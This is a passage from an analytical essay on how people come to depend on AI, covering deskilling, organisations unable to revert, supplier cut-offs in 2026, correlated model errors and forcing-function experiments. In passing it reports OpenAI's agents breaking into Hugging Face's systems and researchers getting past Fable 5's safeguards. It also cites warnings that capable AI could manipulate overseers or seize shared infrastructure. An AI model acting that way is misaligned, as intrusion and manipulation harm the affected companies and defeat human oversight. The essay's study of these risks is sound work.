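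But the BEA also thought that a better overview of the aircraft's situation would probably help pilots understand a stall warning. Tools that leave an overseer with fewer decisions to make could also help without requiring more of her attention. The reply by Mitchell and colleagues therefore shows that tools may not be enough, but gives little reason to expect them to fail in general.

Mitchell and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated that alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend, will fulfil the more ambitious hope of making supervision unnecessary. Recent events support them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and Ghosh work. The paper cites an investigation of the incident by the research organisation METR.

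Their other replies are less convincing. They point out that laws and safety frameworks still require oversight, but a requirement doesn't show that oversight works or will always be needed. They also argue that ratings from inattentive people can't train a model to support good supervision. That may be true, but developers could align models by other means.

People would have to establish that a system was aligned before they could safely stop supervising it. If they can't judge its work, they may not be able to tell a system that does what they intend from one that only appears to. They would then be giving up supervision without good evidence that it was safe.

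### When the supervisor could never have done the task

Supervision can fail even when operators stay in practice. Bainbridge pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking that it is working properly. The computer may consider more factors and decide faster than she can follow, so she can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge more generally whether its decisions seem "acceptable". But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough, her judgement isn't good enough for this check either.

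AGI could extend that problem from particular control tasks to most cognitive work. A radiologist who once read scans can compare the system's reading with her own, and the hospital can retrain her if she is out of practice. But if an AGI recommends a treatment based on a pattern across millions of patients that no doctor could have found, the doctor supervising it has no independent answer to compare with the recommendation. The crew of flight 447 failed at something people can learn to do, whereas retraining wouldn't help this doctor, because no human ever had the skill.

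Any answer for AGI is an extrapolation, since nobody has studied people supervising one. Some of an AGI's work might be easy to check. For example, doctors could compare how patients fared with and without a treatment it recommended. That comparison would be much less useful if the AGI gave every patient different advice.

Bainbridge suggested a way to let people check a computer's decisions in detail. The computer would have to use methods and criteria they understood, and work at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. For AGI, that could mean giving up much of the benefit.

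Some failures happen within seconds, leaving no time for anyone to take over. Bainbridge wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

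## Why do organisations find it hard to go back?

In the first month after buying its AI system, the hospital could have handed the work back to its twelve radiologists. Now only three are left, too few to take it over. Managers can reach this point without anyone choosing it, through a series of sensible decisions about staff, training and software.

### How a habit becomes a routine

Often the hospital doesn't replace people who leave. When a radiologist retires, her manager compares the cost of hiring a replacement with the cost of letting the AI system cover her share. The system already reads most scans, so leaving the post empty saves a salary and hardly changes the service. The same comparison comes up at the next retirement, and each unfilled post leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

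Beginners lose their training for a different reason. Trainee radiologists usually start with routine scans, new programmers with small fixes to existing code, and young lawyers with first drafts of ordinary contracts. Employers pay for this work because they need it done, and beginners learn by doing it. AI systems tend to take over routine work early, and a firm that gives it to them may end much of its training without cutting a training budget. To keep the training, the firm would have to pay beginners for work it no longer needs them to do.

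Paying for a beginner's practice is also risky, because a rival can hire her once she is trained. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training. This problem is older than AI, but until now firms have got some useful work from their trainees in return.

Staff rebuild procedures and data around the AI system. They write instructions that suit one model, connect it to patient records and teach new colleagues to work with its reports. This raises switching costs, which are the money, time and errors involved in moving to another supplier or way of working. Managers may also make AI use compulsory. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US defence official who turns away staff whose work they haven't "run through AI at least once". The official wanted people to learn to use AI, which is also a skill, but such a rule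 means people do less work entirely without it.

Going back can become harder even if nobody leaves, because the amount of work can grow. Suppose twelve radiologists each read fifty scans a day, or 600 in total. An AI system then makes scans so cheap that doctors order three times as many. Reading 1,800 scans a day at the old pace would take 36 radiologists, so the hospital could not run its present service without AI even if all twelve had kept their skills.

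Competition also makes it hard to go back. An insurer that returns to human claims handlers on its own, and takes a week to settle a claim, will lose customers to one that settles claims in an hour with AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that careful companies fall behind applies to companies that want to reverse automation. The pressure is weaker where customers can't easily leave or where regulators set the same rules for everyone.

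### A team of twenty that stops hiring juniors

A small calculation shows how quickly ordinary turnover can remove a skill. Suppose a bank has 20 programmers who look after its payment software. These assumptions are invented:

- Each year 10% of the team leaves, whatever their experience.
- The bank hires two beginners a year to replace them.
- A beginner needs five years of practice to do the work unaided.

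Under these assumptions the team stays at 20. About 12 of them (20 × 0.9⁵) have at least five years' experience and can do the work unaided, while the other 8 are still learning.

The bank then buys an AI system that does the beginners' tasks, and it stops hiring. The eight learners switch to supervising the system and never finish their training. After *n* years, a share of 0.9^*n* of the original team is still there:

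| Years after hiring stops | Staff left | Fully trained staff left | Fully trained staff if hiring had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 12 |

The four trained programmers have spent ten years mostly supervising. If half of them have lost the skill through lack of practice, two people can still do the work by hand, compared with twelve before. The bank's accounts show only that a team of seven now does the work of twenty.

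Suppose the bank loses the AI system in year ten. The two remaining experts can each teach two beginners, who need five years to learn the work. At the same rate of turnover, about 2.4 of the four beginners and 1.2 of the two experts would still be there in year fifteen, leaving the bank with three or four trained people.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the eight learners. If the bank lets them finish their training and everyone stays in practice, seven people instead of two can do the work after ten years. The bank could also hire again in year three, when about nine of the twelve experts would still be there to teach.

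It could also hire experienced programmers from other firms, as employers usually do to fill a sudden gap, but only if those firms have kept training people.

### How much work organisations give to AI

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and sells a coding tool, so it benefits from a high figure.

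Most firms are far from that point. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026.

These figures measure use, which isn't yet dependence. Suppose a company's programmers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they still write 100 and an AI system adds 400, the AI's share is 80%, but the programmers get as much practice as before. If the company still produces only 100 units and AI writes 80 of them, the share is also 80%, but the programmers have lost most of their practice. The Census figure doesn't measure dependence either. It counts firms that use AI, and a firm that uses a chatbot for advertisements may lose very little if the chatbot disappears.

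To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how many employees could do the work unaided, how long the firm would take to restore an acceptable service without AI, and how much it would lose in the meantime. Losing access to an AI system partly tests this, but a firm that responds by switching to another supplier has shown only that it doesn't depend on the first one. It may still be unable to work without AI, and switching suppliers doesn't bring back employees who could do the work unaided.

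### Fable 5 and Cursor

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The suspension is poor evidence of dependence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so customers had little time to retrain staff or rebuild procedures around it. They also had an easy substitute, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models were unaffected.

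The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested less capable models, including two from other companies, many could find the same vulnerabilities. This suggests customers could have used other models for at least this kind of work, though Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no unusual danger.

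*Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes some users' complaints about price limits, blocked biology questions and tighter coding restrictions when the model came back. New safeguards sent some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. These users wanted the better model at the old price, but their complaints don't show that they couldn't work without it.

The lack of notice was more worrying. Anthropic disabled the models on the day it received the order. If the order had covered every Claude model, or one that companies had used for three years, those companies would have had no time to prepare. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, pointed out that companies may have built a restricted model into internal tools and autonomous agents, some of which send it requests automatically. A company might first have to find out where it was using the model.

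Users of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, had much more warning. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the tool on 12 November. That gave developers 76 days to prepare, although OpenAI withheld its future models from Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts.

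They had several substitutes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three:

- Developers could connect Cursor to their own paid OpenAI account. This would keep chat and some agent functions, but not automatic code completion, background agents or automations.
- They could install OpenAI's own coding agent inside Cursor.
- They could choose a different model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of Cursor's own.

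Most developers would probably have noticed little. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers. Tom's Guide instead gives 5% as OpenAI's share of model traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so it was ready to take on some of the work.

OpenAI did not cut off access. It extended it on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor had by then become Grok Build. The episode suggests that Cursor's users could easily have changed supplier, though nobody had to. It is not evidence that they could have written their code without AI, since every option on the list also used AI.

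That September, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after incidents involving its agents. The Associated Press reported this as a pause in training, which would have affected OpenAI's own research more than its customers' work, so we can learn little from it about whether customers could do without the models. But it shows that a supplier may stop using its best systems for safety reasons, without a government order or a dispute with a customer.

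### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense had a much harder time giving up Claude, the first AI model approved for its classified networks. Staff used it to analyse intelligence, search large datasets and write software. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months from 27 February to stop using its products.

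The hard part of removing Claude from the Pentagon's software was replacing what people had built around it. A source close to Palantir, a defence software company, told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was "simple". But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool. A source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

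*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Reuters, published in Military Times, 2026) reports that developers expected to lose agents they had created to search data. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as Hegseth had allowed. An official said people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

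The return to Excel is the clearest example in these cases of people going back to an older way of working. It suggests that the Pentagon could still do some of its work without AI after a short period of heavy use. Claude had been used in government work only since 2024, so most of the staff had presumably done these tasks without it before. People who had used AI for their whole careers might not have been able to go back.

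The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Anthropic's products. It told the BBC on 5 October, more than five weeks late, that it had stopped. In the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the researcher and former defence official Lauren Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play".

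Technical difficulty only partly explains the seven months. Some staff didn't want to stop using Claude, and several thought it was better than its rivals. Military Times reported that some people were deliberately delaying its replacement, and that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Legal uncertainty also contributed until late September, when MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude the company.

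Accounts of the disruption also conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the week before the October statement. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael was defending his department's policy and Sankar his company's product, while many of the people who described problems were anonymous and preferred Claude.

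The Pentagon depended on Claude for a time, in that it couldn't have removed the model within days without serious disruption. It kept using Claude during a war while it prepared alternatives. By October it had apparently replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others, so its dependence on one supplier was reversible. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. The outcome might have been much worse if the cut-off had been as sudden as the one for Fable 5.

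The Pentagon's dependence on AI in general may have grown during the same months. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI could now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40 hours a week, that would be a cut from 4,000 hours of work to four. This is a vendor's claim from a television interview and needs independent confirmation. But if it is even roughly true, having several AI suppliers would not let commanders go back to human planning. For that, they would need dozens of trained planners and would have to wait two weeks for plans they had come to expect the same day.

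AGI could make organisations less dependent on a particular supplier without making them much less dependent on AI. A general system might rewrite prompts for a rival's model, rebuild the workflows and test the result within hours, which would make changing suppliers far easier than it was for the Pentagon. But it couldn't shorten the years people need to learn the work by nearly as much. This is speculation about systems that don't yet exist, but if it's right, easy switching between AI suppliers wouldn't show that organisations could still manage without AI.

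## What changes when people depend on one system rather than many?

Depending on a single AGI and depending on many agents could both be hazardous, but for partly different reasons. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold models that did much the same work. If a single AGI did most of a country's cognitive work, there might be nothing to replace it with. If thousands of specialised agents did that work together, a hospital might easily replace any one of them but be unable to find which one had gone wrong.

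### One system that everything uses

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops everything that relies on it. Suppose many hospitals use one AGI to read scans, schedule operations and check prescriptions. An outage would stop all three at every hospital at once. The provider could guard against broken hardware by running copies in several data centres, but this wouldn't protect against a flaw in the model, because every copy would have it. If the model tended to miss one kind of tumour, it would endanger patients at all of these hospitals, not just the patients of one radiologist.

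Asking a second copy of an AI to check the first helps little with flaws they share. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small language model, both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Nobody knows whether copies of an AGI would fail together as often. If they did, a hospital with access to only one AGI would have no real second opinion unless it had kept people who could give one.

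A provider's leverage depends on what its customers would lose by refusing its terms. Suppose a hospital could go back to human radiologists at an extra cost of £2 million a year. If the provider raised its yearly price by much more than that, the hospital would leave. But if the radiologists no longer exist and no rival sells a comparable system, the only limit is what the hospital can pay. The provider could also demand patient data, or a promise not to sue. Governments have dealt with monopolies in water and electricity by controlling prices or taking over the service, but a government that ran its own offices on the same AGI would have little leverage too.

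Shutting down a system also does more harm per user when everybody uses it. Suppose ten hospitals serve a region, and a director suspects that an AI system used there has begun to miss tumours. A faulty system does 10 units of harm a week at each hospital that uses it (the numbers here are invented). If only one hospital uses it, the other nine can take its patients, and a week without the system does 1 unit of harm. The hospital should switch it off if the chance of a fault is above 10%, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. If all ten use it, none can cover for another, and a week without it might do 8 units of harm at each, so they should switch it off only if the chance of a fault is above 80%. A director who thought a fault 30% likely would reasonably switch the system off in the first case and leave it running in the second.

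The provider may have less disruptive options than a full shutdown. It could switch off only the scan reading, or return every hospital to last month's version, though that version may have the same flaw and becomes less useful as hospitals reorganise their work around what the new one can do. The provider could also correct a flaw everywhere at once, which is probably the best safety argument for having one system.

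### Many agents that rely on one another

In a patchwork AGI, no agent does the whole job, so each relies on the work of others. Suppose an agent copying a doctor's referral writes "left kidney" instead of "right kidney". The agents that book the surgeon, reserve the theatre and prepare the consent form could all do their work correctly and still send the patient for the wrong operation. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) points out, in a review of earlier research, that such errors are hard to detect and trace because one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

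Each agent in a long chain must be very reliable. If a task passes through 20 agents, each right 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, assuming the failures are independent. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each agent could fail only about once in 2,000 tasks. A hospital that tested each agent separately would find it right 99% of the time, and might not realise that nearly one task in five went wrong.

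Checks between agents make a large difference. If a check after every step caught and repaired nine errors in ten, each step would fail 0.1% of the time and the whole task would succeed about 98% of the time. Many errors are also harmless. The 82% figure therefore shows the risk of unchecked chains but is a poor forecast of how well networks of agents will work.

If 20 agents in a chain shared a model and all failed on exactly the same 1% of tasks, the chain would succeed 99% of the time, because fewer tasks would be affected than if the agents failed on different ones. But when they did fail, no agent in the chain could correct the others.

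Errors can also gain credibility as they spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. An overseer who sees five agents agree may count five confirmations, even if one agent made a mistake and the other four accepted it. Both reports catalogue possible failures, so they are better evidence that errors can spread this way than of how often they will.

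When a chain of agents fails, it may be unclear who should be held responsible. A software company might own the agent that copied the referral, the hospital the booking agent, and an insurer the agent that approved payment. Each owner except the first can show that its agent carried out the previous agent's request. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands". They think the law can adapt, because it already holds a company liable as a single body for what its employees do together. That precedent fits agents run by one company better than agents from several owners working together on one task.

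Unclear responsibility can also leave people without a fallback, because nobody may step in to pay for one. A hospital that relies on one provider can demand a backup service in the contract. If the hospital uses 20 agents from 12 suppliers, each supplier may assume that another has arranged the backup.

There may also be no single place to intervene. An organisation can stop every agent if it runs them all, but it can stop only its own if they work in a marketplace shared with other companies or deal with strangers on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that some failures come from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach.

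Stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has already passed on to others, so Tomašev and colleagues want systems that track every delegated subtask and allow overseers to stop those as well. They also propose circuit breakers, which would automatically slow or pause agents after a warning sign such as a sudden rise in transactions. The strongest version would pause all "non-essential" activity by agents. But as people depend on agents for more of their work, less of that activity is non-essential. People would then be reluctant to use this safeguard, just as they would be reluctant to switch off a single AGI they depended on.

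Tomašev and colleagues still think that a network may be "more governable" than a single AGI. Regulators could watch what agents send one another and set rules for it, whereas the reasoning inside one model is hard to observe. This is plausible in a marketplace whose operator records every transaction, but much less so on the open internet. The operator would also become a new single point of failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of this central infrastructure.

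### When a second system protects people

Having more systems makes people safer only if another system can do the same work when one fails. A task passed along a chain of twenty agents can fail at any of them, but if each agent can do the whole task, there are nineteen backups. Gharbawi writes in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that distributed AGI systems have no single points of failure because other parts can compensate for one that breaks. But a patchwork of specialists might contain just one agent that reads scans, and no other part could take over if it broke.

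Even systems that do the same job can fail together. Suppose a hospital has two AI systems read every scan, each fails on 1% of scans, and patients come to harm only when both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of scans, which is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, such as a batch of mislabelled training scans that both companies bought. The calculation then has two parts:

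- The common cause makes both systems fail on 0.1% of scans.
- Each system's other failures affect 0.9% of scans, and these coincide by chance on 0.009 × 0.009 of scans, or about 0.008%.

Both systems therefore fail together on about 11 in 10,000 scans instead of 1. More than nine tenths of these joint failures now come from the common cause, so the hospital would gain little by reducing either system's separate errors.

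Engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is typically about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when the parts share an environment, design or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that such a failure needs both a cause and a "coupling factor", which lets the cause affect several components. For AI systems, the coupling factor could be a shared base model, training set or cloud provider.

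The beta factor may be much higher for AI than for electronics. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) estimates a beta factor of up to 46% from an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. An engineering standard gives 0.5% to 5% for electronics of different designs. At 46%, the hospital's two systems would both fail on about 0.46% of scans, so the second would catch only about half of the first one's mistakes. The 46% figure is pessimistic, as it is the highest value that fits the data, and it assumes that each judge misses 10% of errors.

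When the systems disagree, someone or something has to choose between them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three agents that vote, and identifies the rule for combining their answers as a single point of failure. If three independent agents each fail 1% of the time, at least two of them fail together about 0.03% of the time. A vote-counting program that failed 0.1% of the time would cause over three times as many failures as agents failing together, and adding agents wouldn't reduce the failures it caused.

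If a radiologist chooses between the two systems' answers, her skill matters again. In the example where a tenth of failures have a common cause, exactly one system fails on about 178 of 10,000 scans. If she reads only the scans on which the systems disagree, she gets some practice on hard cases but never sees the 11 on which both made the same mistake.

Having several AI providers can protect people even if their systems make the same mistakes. Three competing companies can't easily triple their prices, however similar their models are. If one goes bankrupt, the other two can take its customers, as long as they have enough computing capacity. So having several providers may do more to limit each one's leverage than to prevent errors.

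### How often different models make the same mistakes

The most direct evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes comes from giving many language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In a dataset of 71 models, these pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

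*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continued up to AGI, systems from rival companies would make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common. The trend could also stop or reverse.

The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how much these models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would often choose the same one. The official answer to a test question can also be incorrect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and attributes the agreement to flaws in the test.

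A hospital with several systems would also want to know how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Comparing systems only two at a time could therefore underestimate the risk that they all fail together. But the 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

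For numerical estimates, we can work out how many independent opinions a group is worth. If the errors of each pair among *n* models have correlation *r*, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.59, so 30 answers were equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65 independent ones. For repeated answers from the same model, the correlation was about 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1. Using different models helped, but with a correlation of 0.59, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent answers.

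Larger models did no better at forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. But the human figures come from other research, and the choice of questions also affects the correlation, because nearly every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something very unlikely happens.

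Other results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, compared with 0.74 in the forecasting study. Claude and Gemini were also the two best models tested, which doesn't fit the trend Kim and colleagues found. The errors of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. The value of a second model's opinion may therefore vary with the kind of work, from useful to almost none.

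Buying from a second company may matter less than choosing a different model. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two identical agents became significantly less likely to fail together when one was replaced with a different model. Once the models differed, choosing them from different companies did not significantly reduce that likelihood further.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models fail together than checking which company made them. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts shared. Across 38 models, the measure of shared failure, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar structure to 0.086 for those with the least. Whether the answers were similar in meaning made almost no difference. The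 relationship was modest, though, and a hospital would still have to test its own systems on its own scans.

Shared errors also affect people who never chose an AI system. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

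In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions in areas such as hiring and lending makes it more likely that some people will be excluded everywhere. They conclude that common objections to algorithmic monoculture fail and that the others aren't decisive. Their argument is about decisions of this kind, though, and a hospital that wants a second reader to catch the first one's mistakes still needs a reader that makes different mistakes.

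People's judgement may also become less independent of AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants appear to be making programmers' code more alike in style, although their approaches to problems remain varied. In competitions with more similar entries, scores also fell more between the public rankings and the final test on hidden data. This is only indirect evidence about human judgement, but a radiologist who learned her work from an AI system's readings could plausibly share its blind spots. She could then still stand in for the system, but the hospital would not have an independent second opinion.

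### Human reliance in work on multi-agent AGI

Research on multi-agent AGI has paid little attention to people losing their skills. Tomašev and colleagues don't discuss overreliance or deskilling. They expect people in a mature economy of agents to mainly do "orchestration and verification", and call for certified overseers with the authority to step in. They also warn that human checks "may prove insufficient", because a capable system could manipulate the overseers or give them more to check than they can manage. But they don't consider that overseers might also fail because they no longer understand the work.

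Their proposal is vulnerable to this problem. It relies on several layers of defence, which would be robust if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". But if AI judges and human overseers had both learned from the same few models, they could fail at the same time.

Hammond and colleagues identify three ways groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely. Their executive summary and overview cover error propagation, correlated failures and unclear accountability, but don't mention human overreliance or deskilling.

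Gharbawi writes that responsibility would be hard to assign if a distributed AGI caused harm, and mentions the danger that a few entities might control the most powerful systems. He doesn't discuss whether banks or their staff might become unable to work without such an AGI.

The claim that people would become dangerously dependent on multi-agent AGI is therefore an inference from research on human skill, and none of these three works makes or tests it. Ahmed and colleagues come closer, arguing that people who delegate their work to AI can lose the ability to step in when it fails, and that the risk increases when they supervise several agents. But their conceptual model still needs testing.

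### What holds in both cases

People lose practice whether they depend on one system or many. A patchwork of specialised agents might leave them more to do at first, since they could fill the gaps between agents. But if the agents set the goals and give people only narrow tasks, those people may not learn enough about the whole process to take it over, even if they work on it every day.

Errors are hard to notice in both cases. People who depend on a single AGI may have nothing independent to compare its answers with. If they depend on many agents, they may have several answers but be unable to tell which ones are independent, or where in a chain of agents a mistake was introduced.

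The biggest difference would probably be the pattern of failures. A single AGI might fail rarely but affect everything at once, while a network of systems might have frequent, smaller failures and occasional cascades. *Managing the Human Fallback* found that workers get practice when AI fails, so frequent failures could help people keep their skills. People would lose that practice if other agents repaired the failures before anyone noticed.

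A provider's leverage over its users is mainly a problem when there is only one provider, while unclear responsibility and the lack of one place to intervene are mainly problems when there are many owners. But the number of agents doesn't determine which problems a hospital has. If it ran forty specialised agents on one company's model, and each relied on the others' work, errors could pass through long chains of agents, every agent could share the same flaw, and the hospital could be unable to leave its supplier.

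## Which design measures reduce overreliance, and do they work?

Developers can build measures against overreliance into an AI system. Some are meant to make people check the system's output more carefully, such as a radiologist reviewing a finding before she signs it. Others are meant to preserve people's skills, so that the radiologist can still read scans herself in ten years. Several experiments have tested whether people can be made to check more carefully, but there is much less evidence about what preserves a skill for years.

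### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think before deciding. Doctors used these steps before AI, including checklists and pauses to rule out other diagnoses. With an AI system, a radiologist might have to record her own reading before she sees the system's, or press a button to ask for it. She can then compare her own reading with the system's.

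Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two versions of the task. Some versions had no AI. Others showed the suggestion and explanation at once, in one case with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing versions made people decide first and then allowed a change, showed the suggestion only on request, or delayed it by 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient to remove as follows:

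| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | AI answer shown at once | AI answer with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, but they would still have done much better on these questions without AI. The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly, so developers can't use this experiment to choose among them.

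Over all the questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people succeeded about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The calculation is rough and the gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

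With very capable systems, forcing could cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an AI were wrong on 1 question in 100 and forcing had the same effects. In 1,000 questions, it would prevent about 2 errors and cause about 50. This is only an illustration, since people would probably behave differently with such a reliable system. But it suggests that forcing suits decisions where accepting a wrong answer from the AI would be far worse than rejecting a right one.

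Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When success required choosing both what to remove and the best replacement, forcing raised the success rate when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among people who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant. But both groups gained about equally on the easier choice of what to remove.

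The participants were doing a 15-minute online task, whereas a radiologist has more skill and more at stake. The blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) advises some caution about claims that a small nudge to think has a big effect.

### Questions about a language model's plan

A language model's output is harder to check than a choice of ingredient. Many systems now show a plan before carrying out a request, but users can approve the plan carelessly too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan would reduce overreliance.

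Researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers then used participants' written feedback to judge whether they had noticed the errors.

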